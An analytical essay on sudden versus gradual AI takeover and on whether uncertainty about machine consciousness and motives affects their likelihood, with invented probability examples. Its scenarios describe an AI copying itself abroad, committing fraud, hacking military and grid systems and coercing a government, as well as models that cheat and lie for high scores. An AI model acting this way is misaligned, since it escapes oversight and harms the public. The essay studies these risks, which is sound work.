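# Sudden and gradual AI takeover, and what uncertainty about minds implies for their likelihood

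## What counts as a sudden or a gradual takeover

An AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems with goals humans would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. It could be sudden, for example if a single program got hold of enough computers, money and weapons within a few weeks. It could also be gradual, if companies, ministries and armies handed their decisions to software over forty years and then found that they could not take them back. People who argue about the likelihood of a takeover often have only one of these cases in mind.

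The phrase "goals humans would not endorse" in the definition excludes an AI system that runs a power grid well, under rules people are content with. A system has a goal in this sense if its behaviour reliably steers toward some outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The phrase "the most consequential decisions" makes the definition strict. Software already sets air fares and chooses which news people see, but governments and company boards can still overrule it.

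In a sudden takeover, humans lose control within days to months, through one decisive course of events. Suppose a company uses an AI system to design its next AI system, and the designs improve faster than the staff can check them. One version copies itself onto rented servers abroad, makes money by fraud, and breaks into military communications and the control systems of electricity networks. When the government orders the company to shut its data centres, the copies abroad cut off the capital's power until the government withdraws the order, eleven weeks after the events began.

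A gradual takeover happens over years or decades, as humans lose control through many smaller failures or handovers. None is decisive alone, so there is no clear date on which control passes. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve its loans, and its rivals do the same because the system costs less than loan officers. A finance ministry then hands over its budget, and a police force hands over its patrols. Each system optimizes something easy to measure, such as reported crime, instead of what people wanted. The officials who could do the work by hand retire. After thirty years, the figures look excellent, but many people's lives have got worse. Parliament votes to go back to the old way, then finds that nobody can collect taxes without the software.

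Under these time limits, a loss of control over fourteen months could count as either sudden or gradual. Such cases are better classified by the second half of each definition, which is about whether one course of events caused the loss or many did, none of which would have been enough alone. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes much the same distinction for existential risk in general, between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk. In one kind of gradual loss, called gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state without anything ever seizing power.

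### Takeoff is not takeover

Takeover scenarios differ in how fast AI capability grows, how fast people lose control, how visible the loss is, and whether people can reverse it. Writers often treat one of these as a proxy for the other three.

Takeoff is the growth of AI capability from about human level to far above it. Most discussions of its speed go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Other writers use the same words for quite different speeds. A textbook by the AI safety centre CeSIA describes a possible slow takeoff in which the economy grows at 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further. That economy would double every three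 to seven years or so, which most people living through it would not consider slow. Under either definition, the speed of a takeoff describes only the machines' capability, so it doesn't show who is in charge of them.

The speed of a takeover is how long it takes people to lose control, which can be much shorter or much longer than the takeoff. Visibility is separate from speed. A sudden takeover might stay secret until it is almost complete, or it might be widely reported from the first day. A gradual one can happen in the open, with official statistics on every step, and people may still not recognize it as a loss of control because each step looks like ordinary automation.

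Reversibility is harder to determine. If engineers can end an AI system's hold on a data centre by cutting the power, they still control the decision that matters most, so no takeover has happened yet under the definition above. In a gradual case, people may remain technically able to go back for decades, while the sacrifices required grow. At some point nobody will be willing to make them. That point may come long before anybody notices a problem, or long after, when the public has complained for years but has no alternative.

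A slow takeoff can end in a sudden takeover. Sotala (2016) observed in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could at some point find a way to make itself far more powerful. For example, AI capability could rise smoothly for twenty-five years, with AI systems coming to run the ports, the grid and most of the army's logistics. A war could then break out and, in the confusion, those systems could stop accepting human orders, all within ten days. A graph of AI capability would show no jump anywhere near that date. Human coups can happen in a similar way, since a country may build up its army over half a century and lose its government to that army in one night.

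A fast takeoff need not produce a takeover. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) includes a story about an android called Tóngzhì, which works with its human creators to redesign itself repeatedly until it approaches superintelligence. It outgrows its body, spreads into the material world, and leaves human civilization in peace. The story can show only that a fast takeoff without a takeover is coherent, and it is no evidence that things would go so well. Even without a takeover, people would face difficulties. The research organisation Forethought lists other problems that a rapid rise in machine intelligence would bring, including the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the world would have to settle these problems far faster than its institutions were built to work.

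The two speeds are separate in principle, but they are related, because the faster capability grows, the less time anyone has to notice a bad system and stop it. The idea of a sudden takeover developed largely as people came to link the two.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to decisive strategic advantage

Kasirzadeh traces the worry that machines could dominate humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded to it in 1863, and then to the mathematicians Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. Most later writers rely on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in a 1965 article. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again. Good called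 the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), takes Good's reasoning as the basic argument for such an explosion. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the AI systems that succeed them and each improvement contributes to the next.

Good's argument is about takeoff, and it contains no timetable. If each generation of machines needed ten years to design the next, his premises would still hold, but the intelligence explosion would take centuries. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He touches on takeover only in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

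In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge dropped Good's condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that the change would come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and that a machine of Good's sort would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. A person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would have nearly two years to plan for every minute that passed outside, and would sooner or later find a way out. The argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that thinking speed is the main limit on escape. Thinking quickly helps less if the prisoner has to wait for a slow guard to open a door.

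Bostrom's book turned these ideas into something closer to a model. He wrote the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Early on, people supply nearly all the effort. At a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to supply most of it, so how fast its intelligence grows depends largely on how intelligent it already is. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it offsets the added effort and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall or stay constant, and concluded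 that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

Grace set out the steps of the argument but did not think it held. She mainly doubted the crossover. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its time, so the next improvement arrives sooner by about that much. For the loop to matter, a project has to produce most of its own inputs, and more attention and money alone will not achieve that. Her example dates from 2014, when AI systems contributed almost nothing to AI research. Anyone making the estimate today would have to measure that contribution again, but the reasoning behind her doubt would be the same.

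Even a very fast takeoff gives one system a great lead in ability, but not yet control of the world. Bostrom connected the two with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position of superiority sufficient for an agent to achieve complete world domination. It adds that the advantage is relative to the agent's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. It also cautions that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

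Commenters on Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, the reading group's next instalment, used historical cases to discuss how big a lead a takeover would require. One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and local rebels had contributed much to those victories, and years later Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit rebels too. The commenter who had brought up the conquistadors also suggested that the United States might have dominated the world in 1945 if it had used its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. A sceptic pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered. These cases settle little, but they show that the size of the required lead depends heavily on how united and how prepared the rest of the world is.

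In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made an economic argument. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change. This conditional claim is the most defensible form of the link between the two speeds, and someone can accept it while doubting that capability will ever grow that fast.

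### Ord's single decisive event

The sudden picture also appears in a definition of existential catastrophe, which is an event that kills off humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord explained that by a catastrophe he meant "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are only "bad in sum". He added that a true existential catastrophe has to be the moment that decides human history, the point at which we failed.

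If the people in the story of the bank, the ministry and the police force never regain any influence over their future, no single decisive event caused that loss, only a series of steps that were bad in combination. A reader who follows Ord's wording must either deny that this is an existential catastrophe, however permanent the result, or pick out one step, perhaps the failed vote in parliament, and treat everything before it as background. Such a definition makes the probability of a gradual existential catastrophe zero by stipulation, not because of any evidence about the world.

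In Ord's favor, his wording follows the ordinary sense of "catastrophe", and every irreversible decline presumably has a last moment at which people could still have turned back. Kasirzadeh's own accumulative hypothesis ends with a triggering event that tips a weakened society into collapse. But the last chance to turn back may pass without any notable event, and the trigger may be a shock that a healthier society would have withstood. Focusing only on that moment leaves out most of the explanation. The definition of takeover used here doesn't require such a moment, so it leaves open which path is more likely.

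### Takeover, extinction, accidents and misuse

AI systems could take over every important decision and still leave the human population alive and even comfortable, if their goals allowed it. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to consider the different ways humans relate to animals. A group could also use AI to design a virus that wiped out humanity. This would not be a takeover, because the AI system would not have decided anything.

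Accidents are not takeovers, even when AI systems do things nobody authorised. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, as OpenAI described in its incident report that August. This was a serious failure of control, but people remained in charge of both companies and decided what to do next. Far worse events could also fall short of takeover. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, and described an AI that acts too early and causes hundreds of millions of deaths. Its goal might be only to gain enough room to act on its own, or to protect itself from other AIs, rather than to take over the world. Such a disaster would be sudden and caused by AI, but it would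 not be a sudden takeover, and an estimate of the likelihood of sudden takeover that includes it will be too high.

Misuse differs from AI takeover in that a human still makes the decisions. If a general uses AI to seize a country, the general's goals prevail, and the event is a human coup. But misuse can turn into a gradual takeover without any further act of force. A ruler who depends on AI systems for his information, his police and his choice of ministers may be deciding very little after some years.

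Arguments over which kind of takeover is more likely often involve three questions about minds: whether a machine could have phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine; how human intelligence works, and whether engineers must know this before they can build something that exceeds it; and whether a machine could have motives of its own. People connect these questions with the speed of a takeover partly because the founding texts of the sudden picture did so. Good wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires more understanding of the human brain, of human thought, or of both. Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake", and accepted that if the philosopher John Searle or the mathematician Roger Penrose was right to doubt that machines can have minds, there might never be a runaway: hardware would become very powerful, but nothing would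 ever "wake up". In the popular version of a sudden takeover, a machine comes to life, outgrows its makers and wants to rule them, so doubting any of these steps seems to cast doubt on the whole scenario. The gradual story, with its loan software and retiring officials, seems to require none of them.

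## The argument from uncertainty about minds, and its logical form

The three questions about minds remain open, and for some people this is a reason to think a sudden takeover less likely than a gradual one. Parts of this argument turn up in magazine columns, academic papers and podcast interviews, usually mixed with other points. The numbered version here is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom commits to every step:

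1. A sudden takeover can happen only if machines can be conscious, if engineers can learn enough about human intelligence to build something that exceeds it, and if machines can have motives of their own.
2. Nobody has settled whether any of these conditions holds.
3. A gradual takeover can happen whether or not they hold.
4. A scenario that depends on several unsettled conditions is less probable than one that does not depend on them.
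5. So a gradual takeover is more probable than a sudden one.

Step 4 usually goes unstated, but without it the first three steps imply nothing about probability. Step 4 is false as a general rule. Flying from London to Sydney requires an aircraft, a crew, fuel and two open runways. Walking and rowing there requires none of these, yet nearly everybody who goes to Sydney flies. The rule is guaranteed to hold only when one outcome is the other plus something extra. For example, a storm with hail cannot be more probable than a storm. A sudden takeover is an alternative to a gradual one, not a gradual one with something added, so comparing their probabilities requires estimating how probable each one's requirements are and how often the outcome follows when they are met.

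### Who holds which premise

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made nearly the whole argument in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He wrote that doomsday scenarios all involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the catastrophe. His example, from the engineer Alan Winfield, has five conditions: people build an AI equal to a human, the AI comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to switch it off. Winfield judged the risk improbable, though not impossible. Shermer added the premise that a computer must have emotions to "want" something.

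Shermer developed this in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (Skeptic, 2024). Natural selection gave humans anger and fear because those feelings helped them survive and reproduce, and Shermer saw no reason to program them into a machine. Without evolved drives, he argued, it would probably never occur to an AI to act against people. He also expected AI to improve in small steps, which would leave time to reprogram a system that developed an unforeseen motive. He did not compare the likelihood of sudden and gradual takeover. His view of small steps fits badly with step 3, because he found them reassuring on the grounds that people would see trouble coming, whereas in a gradual takeover each step looks too harmless to resist.

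Other writers each support a single premise. On intelligence, Kelly (2017), a co-founder of Wired, identified five assumptions in the takeover scenario, including that engineers can make human intelligence in silicon. That is weaker than the claim that they must first understand it. On motives, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, questioned the idea that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. They called more mundane risks "far more likely". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes the argument that an AI would have no incentive to improve itself unless somebody gave it that desire. If so, both the takeoff and the takeover would require motives.

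Live Science's 2026 opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* comes nearest to supporting the gradual half of the argument. It warns less about very intelligent systems than about incomplete ones that pursue narrow objectives and have access to critical infrastructure. Its author thinks that if advanced AI ever exerted control, it would most likely do so by influencing people and institutions. But he expects AI to become "an expensive disappointment" instead, so even this piece gives no reason to think that a gradual takeover is probable in absolute terms.

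### The inference in numbers

Suppose that a sudden takeover does have three requirements: that machines can be conscious (C), that engineers can learn enough about human intelligence to exceed it (I), and that machines can have motives of their own (M). The rules of probability then give

P(sudden) = P(C) × P(I given C) × P(M given C and I) × P(sudden given C, I and M)

The last factor is included because a takeover might not happen even if all three conditions held. Every factor below 1 makes the product smaller, so the argument is at least correct that doubt about a real requirement lowers the probability of anything that depends on it.

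In this example with invented numbers, the three requirements are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. If all three hold, the chance of a sudden takeover is 0.4. The overall chance of a sudden takeover is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05. If the chance of a gradual takeover is 0.15, a gradual takeover is three times as likely as a sudden one.

Two doubts about consciousness change this calculation in opposite directions. The probability falls to zero if a sudden takeover requires consciousness and no machine can have it. If consciousness is not required, its factor is removed and the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. Defenders of the sudden scenario take the second view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the question on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* Their best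 guess is that superintelligent machines would not be conscious, but they say this guess is unimportant to their argument.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which aims to refute Bostrom's argument, doesn't include a step about consciousness in its summary of it either. It restates as numbered propositions his path from intelligence explosion to decisive strategic advantage and his claim that a machine's goals are unlikely to match human values. If we drop the intelligence requirement as well as consciousness, the invented figure for sudden takeover becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which makes it more probable than gradual takeover. This assumes the last factor stays at 0.4. Someone who thinks conscious machines would be more formidable opponents should lower that factor when consciousness becomes optional.

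The three requirements may also depend on one another. Suppose that consciousness, intelligence and motives all require some feature of living brains, so that all three requirements hold if computers can have that feature and fail otherwise. The chance that all three hold is then 0.5 instead of 0.125, and the probability of a sudden takeover is 0.20 even if it needs all three. Weaker dependence gives a probability between this figure and the one for independent requirements. For example, if the intelligence requirement has a 0.8 chance of holding given the consciousness requirement, and the motives requirement a 0.9 chance given both, the probability of a sudden takeover is 0.144, just below the figure for a gradual one.

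Shermer's own premise creates such a link. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI without feelings could not want anything. If that is right, any machine with motives is conscious, so multiplying by a separate factor for consciousness counts the same doubt twice.

A requirement that both scenarios share cannot change their ranking. Suppose that both need AI research to continue for another twenty years, and that the chance of this is 0.5. The chance of sudden takeover falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and that of gradual takeover from 0.15 to 0.075, so gradual takeover is still three times as likely. The ranking can change, however, if a requirement counted only against sudden takeover in fact applies to both. Gradual takeover also involves AI systems with goals that humans would not endorse, even if these are only functional goals, such as steering toward lower reported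 crime. Suppose that motives in this thin sense are the ones that matter, and that 0.15 is the chance of gradual takeover if machines can have them. The chance of gradual takeover then falls to 0.075. If the consciousness requirement is also removed, the chance of sudden takeover is 0.10, making it the more likely scenario even though it still has one more requirement.

| Version of the invented example | Sudden | Gradual |
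|---|---|---|
| Three independent requirements | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Consciousness not required | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Only motives required | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Three perfectly correlated requirements | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Consciousness not required, motives required for both | 0.10 | 0.075 |

### Ignorance as evidence for the slower outcome

The 0.5 in the example is a convention for questions that nobody can answer, not a measurement. Using it makes the estimate depend on how many questions someone chooses to ask. One person could combine the three questions into one, asking whether the facts about minds permit a sudden takeover, and assign that 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.20. Another could split each question into two independent halves, assign each half 0.5, and get about 0.006. The first estimate is more than thirty times the second, although both people know equally little about minds.

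Sceptics of sudden takeover can reply that they don't need the figure of 0.5, because any doubt about a real requirement makes a sudden takeover less likely than if the requirement certainly held, and doesn't change the probability of a gradual one. They are right about the direction, but which kind is more likely also depends on the size of the drop. If each requirement has a 0.9 probability of holding, the probability of a sudden takeover falls from 0.40 to about 0.29, which is still nearly twice that of a gradual one.

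The argument also gives no basis for the 0.15. A scenario that avoids the three requirements about minds may still require competitors to keep delegating, governments to miss or tolerate the harm, and people to become unable to go back. Anyone who lowers their estimate for a sudden takeover because its steps are unproven has to do the same for a gradual one. For example, if a gradual takeover needed ten institutions to leave their handovers in place, and each had an independent 0.8 chance of doing so, the probability that all ten would do so would be only about 0.11.

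### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long chains are also prone to what Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", a way of making almost any outcome look improbable by listing many stages that have to occur, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying. The result looks rigorous, but three errors tend to make it too low. People estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier ones have occurred, they hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and they leave out routes that bypass a stage.

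Winfield gave no numbers for his five conditions. Giving each a probability of 0.5 yields a product of about 0.03. But meeting one condition changes the odds of the next. An AI that fully understands how it works is more likely than most to be able to improve itself, and a superintelligent AI would be harder to switch off than today's software. Someone who takes this into account might choose 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. These numbers are invented too, but their product is about 0.16, five times as high. One of the conditions may also be unnecessary, since human engineers could improve an AI system that does not understand itself.

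Several independent reasons may also support a single stage. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* outlines the usual case for AI risk before criticizing it. The first step in that case is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, for three reasons: goal-directed behavior is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and systems that are somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. If each reason had an independent 0.5 chance of being enough by itself, the chance that at least one was enough would be 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Multiplying the three probabilities, as if all three reasons were necessary, would give 0.125.

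Multiplying the probabilities still gives exactly the right answer, however small, if every condition is necessary and each factor is estimated assuming that the earlier conditions are met. People also make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although each added detail can only lower its probability. A defender of sudden takeover who dismisses every small product as a fallacy has given up on estimating probabilities. To rebut a small product, the defender has to show which factor is too low or which condition a takeover could do without.

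### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a chain of this sort for a real estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered whether the following would all come true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using models of the world that represent what gaining power over people would achieve.
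2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
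6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, so the calculation does not assume that the premises are independent. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. If all six probabilities were equal, each would be about 0.61 for a total of 5 percent and about 0.68 for a total of 10 percent. A moderate increase in each probability can therefore double the total. Carlsmith described his estimate as highly unstable, warned about attaching subjective probabilities to loosely defined claims, and added an appendix on the problems of multi-step arguments.

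None of Carlsmith's premises is about consciousness or understanding the brain. They address intelligence in terms of what the systems can do, and motives in terms of whether the systems plan and seek power. A sceptic can object that one of these has a further requirement, for example that long-term planning requires feelings. That would be a reason to lower the probability of the first premise, but not to multiply the final 5 percent by another 0.5, because Carlsmith's figure for the first premise should already include any doubt about whether such systems are possible.

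His figure covers both sudden takeovers and gradual ones in which AI systems seek power. He put less emphasis than some earlier writers on very rapid growth in capability and on one actor dominating the world. Because the fifth premise counts power-seeking in aggregate, many failures over many years could satisfy it. The figure leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which nothing seeks power.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the same reasoning differently. It matches Carlsmith's premises to closely related claims and lists situational awareness as a separate precondition. A system is situationally aware in this sense if it has the information that it is an AI system and can tell whether it is in training or in use. Listing this precondition separately does not make the catastrophe less probable, because Carlsmith's premises already cover much of it.

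Paul Christiano gives a more recent and far higher estimate in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In 2014, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capability changed rapidly. He now expects much faster gains within a year or two, and thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. His estimate assumes little restraint and Carlsmith's does not, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the risk has grown. Christiano's worry also starts from observed behavior, particularly models that cheat and lie to get high scores, rather than from a theory of what it is like to be a model.

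### Uncertainty in both directions

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied to Shermer, who had accused the pessimists of a false analogy between human and machine minds. Torres agreed that the two may differ greatly but considered this one of the main reasons for concern, because people might be unable to predict or understand a superintelligence with an unfamiliar design. Torres also rejected Shermer's appeal to gradual progress in most technologies, because AI systems, unlike cars, may be able to build better versions of themselves. Torres wrote that no one really knows how probable the resulting intelligence explosion is.

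*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof of part of this argument. If a person could always predict the decisions of a machine smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the machine, which is a contradiction. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy notes that the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves but could predict that it would try to win. Similarly, people facing a hostile superintelligence would be unable to prepare for its particular moves. But the proof does not address whether a machine would be hostile, so it cannot by itself make a sudden takeover more probable than a gradual one.

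Wide uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more probable. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that takeoff will last ten years. If the forecaster is 90 percent sure that it will take between seven and fourteen years, a takeoff of less than one year is extremely unlikely. If the 90 percent range is one to a hundred years, with equal chances of missing on either side, there is a 5 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 5 percent chance that it lasts more than a century. However, surprises include unexpected obstacles, and a fast takeoff is not itself a takeover.

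Whether uncertainty about a requirement should raise or lower an estimate depends on where the estimate started. Someone who was sure that machines could have dangerous motives should think a takeover less probable after learning that the question is open, while someone who was sure they could not should think it more probable. In the invented example with three independent requirements, raising the probability of the motive requirement from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability of a sudden takeover from 0 to 0.05. The argument from uncertainty is strongest against people who took the requirements for granted, and it does not support people who had ruled them out.

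Both patterns appear in real debates. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a set of language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026, and to fill in premises that speakers left unsaid. One optimistic argument, found in six chains from five speakers, is that AI lacks any drive to dominate or preserve itself because people design it instead of evolving it. One pessimistic argument, found in five chains from four speakers, is that a superintelligence need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, so people will fail to recognize or predict it and it can come to dominate them. Both arguments start from the premise that the machine is unlike a human being, but they reach different conclusions.

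The number of premises in an argument was a poor guide to how doubtful its conclusion was. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at more length. Lowering confidence in a conclusion by a fixed percentage for each premise would penalize speakers for explaining themselves.

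They also compared optimistic and pessimistic chains in pairs to find the root disagreements, from which the others followed. On existential risk, 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. Of the root disagreements, 40 percent were about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 19 percent were about present facts, although such facts were 39 percent of all the premises. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models supplied many of the unspoken premises, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains they checked.

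The argument from uncertainty fits this pattern. One premise is that the questions about minds remain open, a claim about present knowledge that Torres and Shermer could both accept. The two sides disagree about another premise, the causal claim that a sudden takeover requires particular answers to those questions. Evidence about what AI systems can do without feelings, or without anyone understanding the brain, can therefore count for or against the argument even if nobody ever explains consciousness.

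## Does a takeover require consciousness

Searle made the best-known case that a takeover requires consciousness. In 2014 he argued that a machine without consciousness cannot want anything, so people need not fear that one will set out to rule them. But "consciousness" has several meanings, and a takeover might require it in only some of these senses.

### Experience, access, self-monitoring and intelligence

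Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that someone who asks whether a dog is conscious may mean several things. The question may be whether the dog understands what he is doing or is running through complicated instincts, whether he knows that he exists, or whether he feels lonely when he yowls after his owner has left.

Loneliness requires phenomenal consciousness, which *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines through examples such as the sting of a pinched hand, a tune hummed silently, and the feeling of thirst. People also have mental states that involve no experience. For example, most readers knew a minute ago that pomegranates are red, but knowing it didn't feel like anything.

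Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. A driver who notices a red light can brake, mention it to a passenger and remember it later. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen thinks that most recent AI systems trivially have something like access consciousness, because the results of some of their computations feed into others. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, also distinguishes experience from self-monitoring, a system's tracking of its own states. A chatbot that writes "I" and describes its own reasoning does some self-monitoring, or appears to, but its training rewards such sentences whether or not it feels anything.

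Intelligence is a separate concept. VanRullen and the neuroscientist Anil Seth both adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition concerns only what a system can do.

An AI system that hides copies of itself has to be intelligent. It has to use what it learns about the servers in its plans, and it has to keep track of where the copies are. So a sudden takeover probably requires access and self-monitoring. Engineers can test for both, and nobody finds them especially mysterious, whereas experience is mysterious. Anyone who argues that a takeover needs "consciousness", and that consciousness is an unsolved problem, may mean access or self-monitoring in the first claim and experience in the second. From here on, "consciousness" means experience.

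### Why the question is open

According to computational functionalism, some kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware carries it out, so a computer with the right program would be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth doubts this and defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Some bodily functions, such as digestion, depend on particular materials, and a computer model of a stomach doesn't digest food. Brains may also rely on continuous electromagnetic fields, drifting chemicals and fine timing, which a digital computer can only approximate. Seth doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, but he thinks it is unlikely on current trajectories and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

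Integrated information theory links consciousness to the way the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Specialists disagree about what this implies for AI. Schwitzgebel writes that, if the theory is right, some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. VanRullen lists it among the theories on which neural networks running on conventional chips cannot be conscious. Part of the disagreement comes from the theory's focus on hardware, since equivalent programs might count as conscious on one machine and unconscious on another. But the two summaries are still hard to reconcile for the systems people use today.

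Schwitzgebel thinks nobody will know in time whether machines are conscious. He lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might consider essential to consciousness, including unity, self-representation and availability to other thinking. He argues that neither introspection, conceptual analysis nor near-future science can establish which are essential. Without that knowledge, nobody can tell whether a machine that has six of the ten is conscious.

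Experts disagree about whether and when AI could be conscious. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers that Schwitzgebel cites, 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious, while the philosopher Ned Block and the linguist Emily Bender think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all.

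So the argument from uncertainty about minds is right that the question is unsettled, but whether this matters for takeover is a separate question. In a 1950 passage that Seth quotes, Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but did not think people had to solve the mystery before they could say whether machines can think.

### Searle's argument

*What Your Computer Can't Know* (Searle, 2014) is a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books. Searle granted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying an aeroplane, where it doesn't matter whether the computer feels anything. But he argued that fear of a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if its motives are real, and that real motives require consciousness. In his view, computers are not conscious and therefore have no beliefs, desires or agency. Their designers have only made them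 behave as if they did.

Searle used chess to show how much he thought a lack of consciousness ruled out. To beat a human rival, the world champion Garry Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, was conscious of none of this, and Searle concluded that it did not literally play chess at all.

Searle still allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, compares this danger to that of fires and nuclear reactors, which harm people when other people misuse them.

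Doubts about whether AI systems can have goals without consciousness don't easily support the view that gradual takeover is more likely than sudden takeover, because both involve AI systems with goals. If loan software can have a goal in the functional sense, which doesn't require consciousness, so can an AI system that breaks into a military network.

A better version of the argument, which Searle did not quite make, is that only consciousness can make an agent pursue power as persistently as people do. A person who wants power keeps looking for it after the first plan fails, notices opportunities that nobody foresaw, and gives up comfort and safety to get it. Perhaps people persist like this because they feel the lack of what they want. If so, a program that only imitates wanting might stop when it reaches a situation unlike anything in its training. This version makes a claim about behaviour,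 so it could turn out to be false even if nobody ever explains experience.

### Goals without feelings

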